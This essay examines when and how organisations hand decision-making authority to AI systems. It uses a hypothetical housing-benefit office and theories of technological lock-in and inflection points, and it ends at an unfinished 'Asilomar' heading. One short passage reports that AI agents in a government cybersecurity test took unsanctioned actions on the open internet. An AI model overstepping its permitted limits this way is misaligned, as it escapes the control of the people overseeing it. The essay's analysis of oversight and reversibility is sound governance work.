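# Virtuous inflection points and the delegation of decision-making authority to AI systems

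## Background: turning points, machines that decide, and why the two belong together

In the governance of technology, an inflection point is a period when a small intervention can still change a technology's long-run course. Delegating decision-making authority to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it the recognised right to settle some question, so that others act on its answer, while keeping the right to withdraw that authority. The two subjects belong together because organisations tend to hand over decisions in stages, and authority that is easy to withdraw early on may be very hard to withdraw later.

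"Virtuous inflection point" is not an established term. The "inflection point" half comes largely from Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who works on emerging technologies. In *A Dangerous Master*, a talk that launched his book of the same name, Wallach (2015) argued that every technology passes through windows in which people can redirect it. The word "virtuous" and the explicit test for it are additions to Wallach's idea. As used here, an inflection point is virtuous if the technology takes a better course from there, if that course tends to sustain itself, and if people can still correct it afterwards.

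### A benefits office hands over its decisions

A hypothetical public office receives 1,000 claims for housing benefit a week. Ten officers read 100 each, so each claim gets 24 minutes in a forty-hour week. An officer checks the rent and income against the documents, phones the claimant if something is missing, and then grants or refuses the claim.

The office buys software that sorts incoming claims into complete, incomplete and possibly fraudulent piles. Officers still decide every claim, but the software has taken over a small decision, because the order of the piles determines who gets an answer this week and who waits a month. The sorting may also influence the officers' decisions by making them more suspicious of files from the fraud pile.

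A year later the software begins to print a recommendation on each file, such as "grant, £412 a month" or "refuse, income too high". Officers are free to ignore it. It is usually right, they agree with it, and the work goes faster, so the office does not replace six officers who leave. The remaining four each have 250 claims a week and under ten minutes per claim, which is enough to glance over a recommendation but not to work out most claims from scratch.

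Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future described a condition much like this one in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of expert views on who will control important decisions in 2035. In the scenario he thought most common, people wrongly believe they are in control. They choose freely, but only among options the system has already narrowed. Cascio thought the harm could be minor as long as people can override the system and do something it does not offer. In the benefits office, that might mean paying an emergency sum while a claimant looks for a missing lease. If the screen offers only "grant" and "refuse", and nobody is sure whether anything else is allowed, the officers have lost some of their discretion even though their job description has not changed.

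Finally, the office lets the software settle every clear claim on its own and send the money. Two officers can handle the unclear claims, about fifty a week, and the complaints. The law may still name the head of the office as the decision-maker, but 950 households a week now get a decision that no official has read.

In this story, a machine came to rule on housing benefit through a series of modest steps, each extending the last, and nobody had to choose that outcome all at once. Businesses are now advised to proceed in much this way. *Gagner en autonomie grâce à des preuves*, a French-language guide from the software vendor GitLab, describes a progression in which the machine first suggests, then acts once a person has approved, and then acts alone within set limits while people handle the exceptions. GitLab tells firms to fix a success rate in advance and to extend the machine's autonomy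 only when it has reached that rate over enough cases, which is sounder than relying on a hunch. Once a step has passed the threshold, however, GitLab reverses the burden of proof, and the firm should ask at each periodic review why it has not yet extended the machine's autonomy. An office that followed only that rule would be regularly prompted to give the machine more authority, but not to consider taking any back.

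Suppose that two years later the office discovers that the software has been wrongly refusing people who earn their wages in cash. If the office had discovered this while the software was only sorting claims, it could have switched the software off that afternoon with some inconvenience. Now it has only two of the ten trained officers it would need to read 1,000 claims a week. The software may be no worse than it was on the day it began paying claims, but it has become harder to do without. In this example, most of that change happened at the recommending stage, when the six officers left and the software still had no formal power.

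### Fixed rules, scoring models and agents

"Software" in the example could mean several different things, and which one it means affects how much an official can know in advance about what the machine will do.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote in advance, such as "refuse any claim where monthly income exceeds £2,000". The rule may be harsh or stupid, but anyone who reads it can predict its result and dispute it.

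A scoring model is a statistical formula whose weights come from past cases. A model fitted to ten thousand old claims might estimate a 7% chance that a new claim contains a false statement. This score affects the claimant only once somebody attaches a rule to it, such as sending every claim above 5% to an investigator. A claimant will find the score harder to dispute than a written rule, because no one picked the weights one by one and the person at the counter probably cannot explain them.

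An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools towards a goal over many steps. Most present-day agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text and computer code. According to *Frontier Radar #1*, from the technology site The Decoder, an agent designs its own plan and then executes it, whereas ordinary automation carries out a plan that somebody has already specified. In a definition that The Decoder quotes, the AI company Anthropic says that a person sets the task and the agent then plans and works independently. At each step, the agent checks its progress against something outside itself, such as the result of a program it has just run. It may come back to the person for information or a judgement, and its builders commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

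An agent in the benefits office might receive the instruction "settle this claim". It opens the file and finds that the lease has expired. It writes to the landlord, looks up the claimant's earnings in a tax register, reads the landlord's reply the next morning, works out the amount and orders the payment. For another claimant, it would take different steps in a different order. No official wrote down the sequence, so none could have approved it in advance. The office can set the agent's goal, decide which registers and accounts it may use, and read the record of its actions afterwards.

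Much therefore depends on the tools. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, examined 177,436 of them by tracking public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It distinguished tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and action tools, which change something in the outside world, such as by editing a file or sending an email. The Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that action tools rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over the sixteen months to February 2026. (The abstract of the full paper gives 27% as the starting point.) The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Downloads show what developers install but give little evidence of what agents then do with it, and nine in ten downloads were for software development and other IT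 work. Still, the ability to pay separated the last stage of the benefits office from the earlier stages, and that ability is spreading quickly.

AI agents do not always stay within the limits people set for them. When the AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, some took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agents ran on leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

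### What agents do unsupervised in late 2026

By November 2026 agents could work alone through long tasks with checkable results, but they did much worse where the work was messy or called for judgement. The evaluation organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person needs for the same task. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in a press account of the update titled *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the length at about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months, but took these figures at least partly from The Information. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none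 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. On GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of long, realistic tasks in eleven fields, the best agent completed only 12%, and every model scored zero in law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the test, adds that SemiAnalysis blamed safety filters for part of the low scores of two leading models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate the length of task that agents can manage in real work.

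These results contradict each other less than they appear to, because they come from different kinds of work. A benefits claim includes tasks with a checkable answer, such as adding up rent and income, and questions that may not have one, such as whether a couple who share a flat also share a household. A test score on arithmetic is poor evidence of how well a system would handle the household question.

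People are delegating tasks to AI agents before the measurements agree. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes business adoption as early but lists several new always-on assistants for professionals and small firms. Users set the limits, receive an alert when the agent needs approval, and can read a log of its steps. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, has tried several such assistants. They get access to the user's computer and accounts, including email and financial documents, and can react while the user is not watching. One of Mollick's agents found a mistake in a letter to his local government and prepared the correction, according to *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Using an agent to write an application for housing benefit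 would be a small extension of this, and another AI system might then decide the claim.

### The question

At which points can people still choose how much authority machines get, and what would make the choice a good one?

The timing matters because people don't necessarily lose control when they hand over a decision. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI might lead to extinction or to a permanent loss of human influence, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, an account of such an outcome needs to explain how those safeguards could stop offering a realistic way back.

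All three safeguards are easy to look for in the benefits office. An officer has an effective decision right if she can overturn a refusal and has time to do it. The office has a replacement if it still employs people who know the work, or could switch suppliers without rebuilding its records. A court or a parliament can order a change. The office has all three safeguards while the software only sorts claims. Once the software pays them, officers formally keep the right to overturn refusals, but two officers cannot exercise it across 1,000 claims, and the court may be the only safeguard that still works. The points worth finding are therefore those just before a safeguard is lost. They may not look important at the time. In this example, the most important decision was probably about staffing.

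It is harder to say what would make the choice a good one, and "keep people in charge" is too simple an answer. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote in the Pew Research Center collection that human control matters more as the risk of machine error rises and as the consequences of a bad decision get worse. By that rule, refusing housing benefit would call for more human control than granting it, because a wrong refusal may lead to a family losing its home, while a wrong grant costs the office some money. By contrast, Marcus Foth wrote in the same collection that, given the problems humanity and the planet face, it would be a good thing if the people now in control of decisions no longer were by 2035.

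We can see that the old benefits office had faults without going as far as Foth. Ten officers with 24 minutes a claim will make mistakes and treat similar cases differently, and a family that waits a month for a correct answer may have lost its flat by then. Counting only the machine's errors would bias the comparison in the officers' favour.

In a virtuous version of the handover, the software might grant clear claims on the day they arrive, while officers decide every refusal. The office would also keep enough trained people to re-read a random sample of the grants each week, and to take the whole job back for a while if the sample showed serious problems. Claimants would get faster answers and so have a reason to support the arrangement, which gives it some chance of lasting, and the office could still correct it. The weak spot is the spare staff, who cost money every year and would seem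 to have little to do as long as the software worked well. A manager looking for savings would probably cut them first.

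## What an inflection point in a technology's course is

People use "inflection point" for at least four different things, and only one of them tells anybody when to act.

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve bending upwards starts to bend downwards, or the reverse. The usual example for new technologies is the S-shaped logistic curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. If N is the number of users, K the ceiling and r a growth rate, then rN(1 − N/K) new users join each year, which is highest when N is half of K. Suppose that 1,000 benefits offices will eventually buy claims software and that r is 0.5. When 100 offices have it, new ones join at a rate of 45 a year. At 500 the rate is 125, and at 900 it is back to 45. The inflection comes at 500 offices, but adoption keeps rising after it, and the software does not suddenly become harder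 to redirect. The inflection is also difficult to spot at the time, because its position depends on the eventual ceiling. If the ceiling were really 2,000 offices, growth would still be speeding up at 500.

A turning point is where a trend reverses direction. For example, if the number of officials who can judge a housing claim without help rose for decades and then began to fall, the peak would be the turning point.

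A tipping point is a threshold past which a change sustains itself. If enough offices bought the software, colleges might stop training claims officers. The remaining offices would then have none to hire and would have to buy the software too, whatever they thought of it. Wallach used "tipping points" in roughly this sense for complex systems, such as financial markets, that reorganise themselves under pressure.

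Wallach uses "inflection point" to mean a limited period in which people can intervene in a technology's course. A tipping point may end this period, and can do so long before adoption reaches half its maximum.

Writers often use the phrase more loosely. Igarapé Institute's *An Inflection Point in the AI Race* (2025) places AI at an inflection point because it has outgrown the narrow systems it began as, which is a change in the technology itself. Even Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), used the term for a whole era in which new technologies would alter human history. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Surviving the Techstorm*, a review of Wallach's book, Eleonore Pauwels describes inflection points as historical junctures followed by good or bad consequences. Almost any event would fit that description, and nobody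 could apply it until the consequences had arrived. These examples suggest why Meisel (2024), in *Accelerating Change But Not Necessarily an Inflection Point*, complains that overuse of the term clouds strategic thinking.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Wallach developed the idea of windows in reply to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the passage and complain that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

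The benefits office ran into this dilemma when it discovered the problem with cash wages only after most of its trained officers had gone.

Knowledge of a technology's effects tends to come late because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only when people use it at scale. Control weakens because some users, and the firms that supply them, acquire an interest in keeping the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against later experience, adds that an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and go to particular people, whereas its harms are often delayed and spread across everyone. The beneficiaries therefore have a reason to organise before the people harmed know about the harm.

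A window for changing a technology's course exists when people learn enough to justify the change before it becomes too difficult for anyone in a position to make it. Collingridge's worry is that people tend to learn enough only after that point.

Wallach rejects what he calls the "simplistic binary logic" of the dilemma, on which it is always either too early or too late to control a technology. This is a little unfair to Collingridge. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* also argues that the dilemma is not a true one, but it quotes him at greater length. In that quotation he calls control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases in which control succeeds.

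He also proposed ways out, which Genus and Stirling list. Societies should keep several technical options open and prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice is wrong. These measures don't require anyone to foresee the harm, because they push back the control date and leave more time to discover it. However, many small, replaceable units usually lack the economies of scale of one large system.

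### Wallach's argument

Wallach's reply to the dilemma comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Every technology passes through windows between early ignorance and late entrenchment.
- A small change made in such a window can lead, over time, to a very different destination.
- People can recognise a window while it is open.
- They should therefore act before it closes.

Wallach stated the claims about windows and small changes outright in his 2015 talk. The claim about recognition is mostly implicit. In *A Comprehensive Set of Approaches to Maintain Control of Emerging Technologies*, a conference abstract from about the same time, his advice was to "recognize inflection points and take concerted action before they disappear", which is of little use if people can see the windows only in retrospect.

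### Do the windows exist?

The record of environmental and safety regulation suggests that they often do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of this regulation and finds that the dilemma was less disabling than Collingridge feared, for reasons that varied by industry.

Regulators can sometimes work out much of a technology's harm before it spreads. Even an entirely new factory process, for example, may emit pollutants whose behaviour in air and water chemists already understand.

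In other cases control lasted longer than the dilemma would suggest. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers reduce emissions. Car makers resisted, often successfully at first, but growing traffic made it harder to deny that the pollution mattered, and better equipment made it harder to claim that reducing it was impossible. Civil aviation and nuclear power stayed controllable for a different reason. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and they can build in several layers of protection.

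This is good evidence against the view that control always comes too late, but weaker evidence for Wallach's claim that *every* technology has its windows. According to the article, catching up counts as success only where nature tolerates the delay without suddenly collapsing. The article also lists kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation and risks from diffuse, poorly defined capabilities. Handing decisions to AI appears to involve both, so past success with exhaust fumes is only limited reassurance. Much of the trouble in the benefits office came from the decision not to replace six officers, which was a response to the software, and an AI agent that settles housing claims could be used in many other kinds of office.

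### Why small early events can matter

The best-known account of how a small event can lock in a technology's course is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it was published, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once somewhat more drivers use one side, it becomes safer to join them, and soon everybody does. A chance event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning may have determined which side they all use.

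The model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. Half are R-users, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-users, who naturally prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to what the next one gets from it. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, the payoffs are:

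| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S-user | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

An S-user chooses A, despite preferring B, when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when *a* − *b* is greater than 20. Once A leads by 21 users, every new adopter chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if B leads by 21.

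Until then, A's lead rises by one when an R-user arrives and falls by one when an S-user arrives, like a running score of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, treats the lead as a random walk between two absorbing barriers and calls each barrier a point of no return. If a user who faces an exact tie sticks to her own preference, the chance that A wins is (21 + its lead) divided by 42. That is 50% with no lead, 62% with a lead of five, and 74% with a lead of ten. Starting with no lead, the contest lasts 441 users on average.

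So Wallach's premise about small changes holds in this model, but as a claim about odds. If the first user happens to be an R-user, A's chance of winning is about 52%, and if she is an S-user it is about 48%. This one accident changes the odds without deciding the outcome, and persuading ten people changes them a good deal more.

"Point of no return" also overstates the barrier, because the course can still be changed just after it tips, though waiting makes the change unaffordable. Suppose A has just gone 21 ahead. The next S-user gains only 0.1 by choosing A, so paying that user slightly more than 0.1 to choose B would reopen the contest. After another hundred users have chosen A, the lead is 121, and reopening the contest means paying the next 101 newcomers in a row to choose B, at a total cost of about 717 in the same units.

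All of this depends on increasing returns. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, any lead corrects itself and early accidents have no lasting effect. Increasing returns are plausible for decision software, since a supplier with more customers sees more cases and can find more errors, and more staff learn to use its product. *Evolution of economies, technologies and other institutions*, an article on Arthur's ideas, holds that increasing returns are the rule in today's economy. That is some reason to expect them in decision software, but it is not a measurement of them in benefits offices.

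### How often does lock-in do harm?

In the contest between A and B, neither outcome is worse overall, because each disappoints one group. Arthur also described a case in which all users are alike and everybody loses. A gives the first user a payoff of 10 and improves by 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at only 4 but improves by 0.3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second user, and each later user chooses A for the same reason. After ninety users, A is worth 19 to the next one. If those ninety had chosen B, B would be worth 31.

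The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people would rarely let this happen. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, describes the dispute. In Arthur's example, nobody owns B and nobody looks ahead. If a firm owned B and knew how good it could become, the firm could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With Arthur's numbers, it would have to give the first twenty users discounts totaling 63, after which B would match A without discounts. This would be an excellent investment, since B later becomes far more valuable. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that a bad outcome will usually last only if fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth, in which case they would not call the outcome inefficient. They knew of no proven case in which a market had stayed with a worse technology that people could have replaced at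 a gain.

Their criticism seriously weakened the two most famous examples. The economist Paul David had argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typing schools taught it first, although the rival Dvorak layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the claim about Dvorak's speed were dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6%. (The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it nearer 10%.) Retraining typists would probably not have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also gave substantial evidence that Betamax, which lost to VHS, was not the better video recorder for most buyers.

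Other cases have held up better. Most of the world's railways use a track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson had worked with it on a coal tramway near Newcastle. He then used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which many early railways copied. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have generally favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, but they do not think conversion is worth the cost.

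British coal wagons are a more serious example. They remained small and antiquated until the mid-twentieth century, although Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulations entitled these owners to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. Britain replaced them only after nationalizing both the railways and the mines. Even this example may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because nobody has worked out whether the benefits of changing the rules sooner would have covered the cost.

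Arthur's defenders replied that people lack foresight. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that Arthur's approach applies where people form expectations from limited information. David had pointed out earlier that a market may lock in before anyone knows how good the alternatives are. A firm that doesn't know B will improve has no reason to spend 63 promoting it.

Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that dramatic, avoidable lock-in is rarer than the popular stories suggest. But they were asking whether markets fail and whether governments could do better. Their definition of market failure excludes losses that nobody foresaw and that are now too expensive to undo, which are the kind Collingridge described. Puffert also notes that their categories leave out who wins and who loses. This matters for delegated decisions because the person a benefits system wrongly refuses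 is not its customer, so she can't switch suppliers and no firm earns a profit by winning her over.

### Can anyone see a window in time?

The premise that people can recognize inflection points is the weakest part of Wallach's argument, and Arthur's model makes it weaker. Arthur defined "historical small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge. An observer with complete information could predict which side of the road the islanders would choose, but nobody has complete information, and nothing about the dog would show that it mattered. The more a technology's course depends on such events, the less chance anyone has of picking out the ones that matter. Evidence that small changes can set a technology's course is therefore partly evidence that people can't recognize those changes.

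Wallach has conceded much of this. He said in his 2015 talk that complex systems sometimes behave unpredictably. In the preface to the 2024 reissue of his book, he wrote that it is difficult to predict when a technology will arrive or become cheap enough to spread, and that his own forecast for clean energy had been wrong because its costs fell much faster than he had expected. He had also anticipated a worldwide pandemic but had no idea when it would come, and without a date, no one can say when the window will close.

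One view in the business literature is more hopeful. According to Coaching for Leaders' *Seeing Around Corners*, an extract from a guide to spotting inflection points in business, the people in direct contact with a change usually notice it well before it reaches the boardroom. This seems plausible for the benefits office. An officer with 250 claims a week would know, long before the head of the office did, that she had stopped checking most of them. But she might not know that this was the change that mattered, and she would have no authority over hiring.

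Recognizing an inflection point may also require less knowledge than predicting its outcome. An observer of Arthur's contest cannot tell which technology will win, but can count the users and see that neither has a decisive lead. In practice, though, nobody knows the payoffs, so nobody knows whether a lead becomes decisive at 21 users or 2,100. An observer who knows that a choice is still open may also not know which option is better. In Arthur's example with the slow starter, B looks worse to everyone who arrives early.

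Some windows of opportunity are nevertheless easy to see because the commitment has a set date, such as when a contract comes up for renewal or a court hears a case. In one of Wallach's examples, the US Supreme Court heard a case on whether anyone could patent human genes. It is harder to tell which of many commitments will turn out to be decisive, and treating all of them as historic would exhaust everyone involved.

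The evidence therefore supports a more modest version of Wallach's advice. People can often see a commitment coming, but they can't reliably tell how much depends on it. So it makes more sense to ask before each sizeable commitment how hard it would be to undo, and to give something up to keep it easy to undo, than to wait for the one right moment to intervene. This is close to what Collingridge originally recommended. The benefits office could have done this without foreseeing the problem with cash wages. Before it let six posts lapse, someone could have worked out how long it would take to hire and train six new officers.

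## What makes an inflection point virtuous

Keeping decisions easy to undo is sensible when nobody knows where they will lead, but it doesn't help anyone choose which decisions to make. A benefits office could keep all ten of its trained officers, reverse every change it ever made, and still serve its claimants badly. It also needs a way to tell a good change of course from a bad one.

By the test used here, a change of course is virtuous if it meets four conditions:

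- The new course is better in expectation than the old one, judged on what people know at the time.
- The new course tends to sustain itself.
- People can still correct it at a cost they could realistically pay.
- The people it affects had a fair say.

The conditions about expected value and self-sustaining change have close relatives in the literature.

### Better in expectation, and correctable if the estimate is wrong

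Judging a course of action in expectation means averaging its possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the benefits office thinks there is an 80% chance that letting the software pay clear claims will do 10 units of good a year, and a 20% chance that it will do 30 units of harm. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units of good a year. On these figures, the office should go ahead, even though it may later regret doing so.

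The nearest established idea is the "existential eucatastrophe", which *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines as an event that makes the expected value of the future much greater than before. The paper's examples include the origin of life and humanity's escape from a worldwide totalitarian regime. If a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 5%, then the expected value of the future is 5 before the escape and 100 after it. The escape is a eucatastrophe even though it only returns humanity to where it was before the regime.

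A virtuous inflection point can be far smaller than a eucatastrophe, but it has to meet conditions that a eucatastrophe does not. The origin of life was a eucatastrophe that nobody chose, and a benevolent dictator could in principle bring about one that no one else wanted or could revise.

The extra conditions are useful because nobody can calculate expected value reliably, and they limit the damage when the calculation is wrong. In principle, a correct calculation would make them redundant. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, so if we care about fairness and about being able to change our minds, expected value already includes both.

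Suppose that keeping enough trained officers costs the office 1 unit a year and lets it stop a harmful system after four months, so that the system does 10 units of harm instead of 30. The office's expected gain rises from 2 to 5. More importantly, the office can be much more wrong about the risk and still expect to gain, because the officers raise the chance of harm at which the software stops being worthwhile from 25% to 45%. If the office believed the chance was 20% when it was 40%, it would lose 6 units a year in expectation without the officers but gain 1 with them.

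### Lasting without being stuck

Good changes often fade. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new results on nuclear fission, because he feared that governments would use them to build a weapon. Some refused, and he could not enforce a ban. The attempt also backfired, according to *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser's history of how societies have governed new technologies. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this to confirm their suspicions, and pressed their own government harder to take fission seriously. Szilard's idea may have been good in expectation, but it depended on every physicist continuing to cooperate.

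Research on climate policy uses the term "positive tipping point" for changes that don't need this kind of constant effort. *Operationalising positive tipping points towards global sustainability* (Lenton, Benson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a point at which people deliberately use a small intervention to set off a large change that reinforces itself. One of its examples is electric cars in Norway. Their market share rose steeply once they cost no more to buy than petrol cars, and the growth of the charging network and the number of cars supported each other. Letting electric cars use bus lanes also helped.

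A virtuous circle is a feedback loop that sustains such a change when the effects are welcome. Lenton and colleagues describe a business and a charity that buy discarded fishing nets from coastal communities in the Philippines and Cameroon and have them recycled into carpet yarn. The villagers earn money by removing nets that would otherwise keep trapping marine life. The term applies to any good course that sustains itself, regardless of how it began or whether anyone could leave it.

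The more a change sustains itself, the harder it is to correct. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that tipping is usually hard to reverse. They suggest starting in small niches with public money and policy, so that a government can withdraw its support if the results are bad. That is good advice for the early stages, but it stops working once the change can sustain itself, because the change will then continue without the subsidy.

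Whether an inflection point is virtuous depends on why the new course lasts. It may last because people benefit from it and keep choosing it, or because they can no longer leave it. Claimants who get their money on the day they apply will defend the new system as long as it pays them correctly, and will turn against it if it stops. An office that has lost its trained officers will keep the system even if it pays people incorrectly. Only the claimants' kind of support is compatible with correction, so the test should count only that kind. Most changes create some support and some dependence, and the balance can shift over time without anyone intending it. Lenton and colleagues worry about one such shift, in which public bodies outsource so much to companies and consultants that all the knowledge ends up outside them.

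### A fair say

People have a fair say if they can find out what someone is proposing, object while the decision can still change, and get an answer from somebody with the power to change it. This is much less than a veto. If everyone affected had to agree, even bad courses would rarely change.

A change can meet the other three conditions and fail this one. Suppose the benefits office decides to pay only into bank accounts. Most claimants get their money sooner and like the change, and the office could go back to posting cheques within a month. But it never asked the claimants who have no bank account. They had a right to be heard, and they knew something the office didn't. Similarly, people who earn their wages in cash could probably have told the office in the first week that its software was refusing them, if anyone had given them a way to.

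Consultation takes time, though, and the opportunity to act may pass before it is finished. A reasonable compromise is to ask for less consultation before a temporary step than before a commitment that will be hard to undo.

### Gene patents

Wallach's best example of an inflection point is *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2013. Myriad had found the location and sequence of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in them raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12% to between 50% and 80%. Myriad patented the isolated genes and sent letters to other laboratories that were testing for the mutations, and those laboratories stopped testing.

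Wallach said in 2015 that the Court had decided human genes could not be patented, and so had "altered the course of genomic history". The ruling, which the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO reproduces, was narrower. The Court held that separating a gene from the DNA around it is not an act of invention, however much work it takes to find the gene. It allowed patents on complementary DNA, which is made in a laboratory and leaves out the stretches that don't code for proteins, unless a strand is so short that it matches natural DNA. It did not rule on new methods of handling genes, new uses of knowledge about BRCA1 and BRCA2, or DNA whose sequence someone has altered.

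Some evidence suggests that the new course was better. *After Myriad*, a review of what followed, reports that two rivals announced BRCA tests on the day of the ruling. In *Statement of Debra Leonard, M.D., Ph.D*, Leonard (2026) told the US Senate that Myriad used to charge about $4,000 to sequence the two genes, while a panel covering dozens of genes can now cost a couple of hundred dollars. Leonard is hardly neutral, as a past president of the association that brought the case, but she also ran a laboratory that received such letters from patent holders. One wanted $25,000 upfront to allow a test for hereditary iron overload, which doctors treat by drawing blood.

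The ruling deserves only part of the credit. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024), in *Sorry you asked?*, point out that the cost of DNA sequencing fell 10,000-fold and that insurers changed how they paid for tests over the same period. Myriad's patents would also have expired within about three years. In their view, the main effect of the Court's decisions was to let laboratories include formerly patented genes in multi-gene tests.

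Supporters of stronger patents reply that the Court drove away investment. Andrei Iancu, a former director of the US patent office, estimated that diagnostics investment fell by more than $9 billion after a related 2012 ruling, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). Cook-Deegan and colleagues accept that venture capital for molecular diagnostics fell relative to other fields, which may have hurt start-ups, but blame several causes, including the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos. They found no shortage of innovation overall. The number of genetic tests on the US market rose from about 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000. The ruling was probably good for patients on balance, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

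The new course also sustains itself, because laboratories have built their work around it. Spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disorder of movement, is now linked to more than 40 genes. Leonard observed that if those genes could be patented again, a laboratory might need licences from 40 patent holders to offer one test. Laboratories therefore have good reason to fight any reversal.

A bill before Congress would replace the Court's exceptions to patentability with a list written by legislators. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on it in July 2026 without reaching a consensus. Peschin (2026), who leads a patient advocacy group and supports the bill, says it would keep the ban on patenting human genes, isolated or not. Leonard thinks this protection is worthless, because any genetic test involves purifying and enriching DNA, and a patent holder could call the result modified. The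 course can still be corrected thirteen years later, as the test requires, but Congress could also change it for the worse.

The result on fair say is mixed. Patients, doctors and advocacy groups joined the lawsuit, and the other side had a full hearing. But the appeals court found that only one plaintiff, a doctor named Harry Ostrer, had standing to sue. If Myriad had never written to him, the patients might have had no case.

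### Pandemic preparedness

Wallach's other example of a window that people used has held up less well. Health authorities feared that swine flu or bird flu would become a pandemic like the one in 1918, so they built up communications and infrastructure to catch an outbreak early. Wallach said in 2015 that this had significantly lowered the chance of such a pandemic and improved the world's ability to deal with one. COVID-19 emerged less than five years later. The World Health Organization estimates that it led, directly or indirectly, to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

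Wallach may still have been right, because a precaution can halve the odds of a disaster that then happens anyway, and COVID-19 might have been worse without the preparations. His claim was also mainly about flu. But he offered no measurement in 2015, and in his 2023 preface he credited the rapid development of mRNA vaccines and did not return to the earlier claim.

Preparedness was almost certainly better in expectation than doing nothing, and governments could easily have changed it. But it didn't sustain itself. In a good year, nothing happens and the money appears wasted, so there is always a case for spending it elsewhere. The US government, for example, handed out much of its N95 mask stockpile during the 2009 swine flu outbreak and had not fully replaced it by 2020.

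### Asilomar

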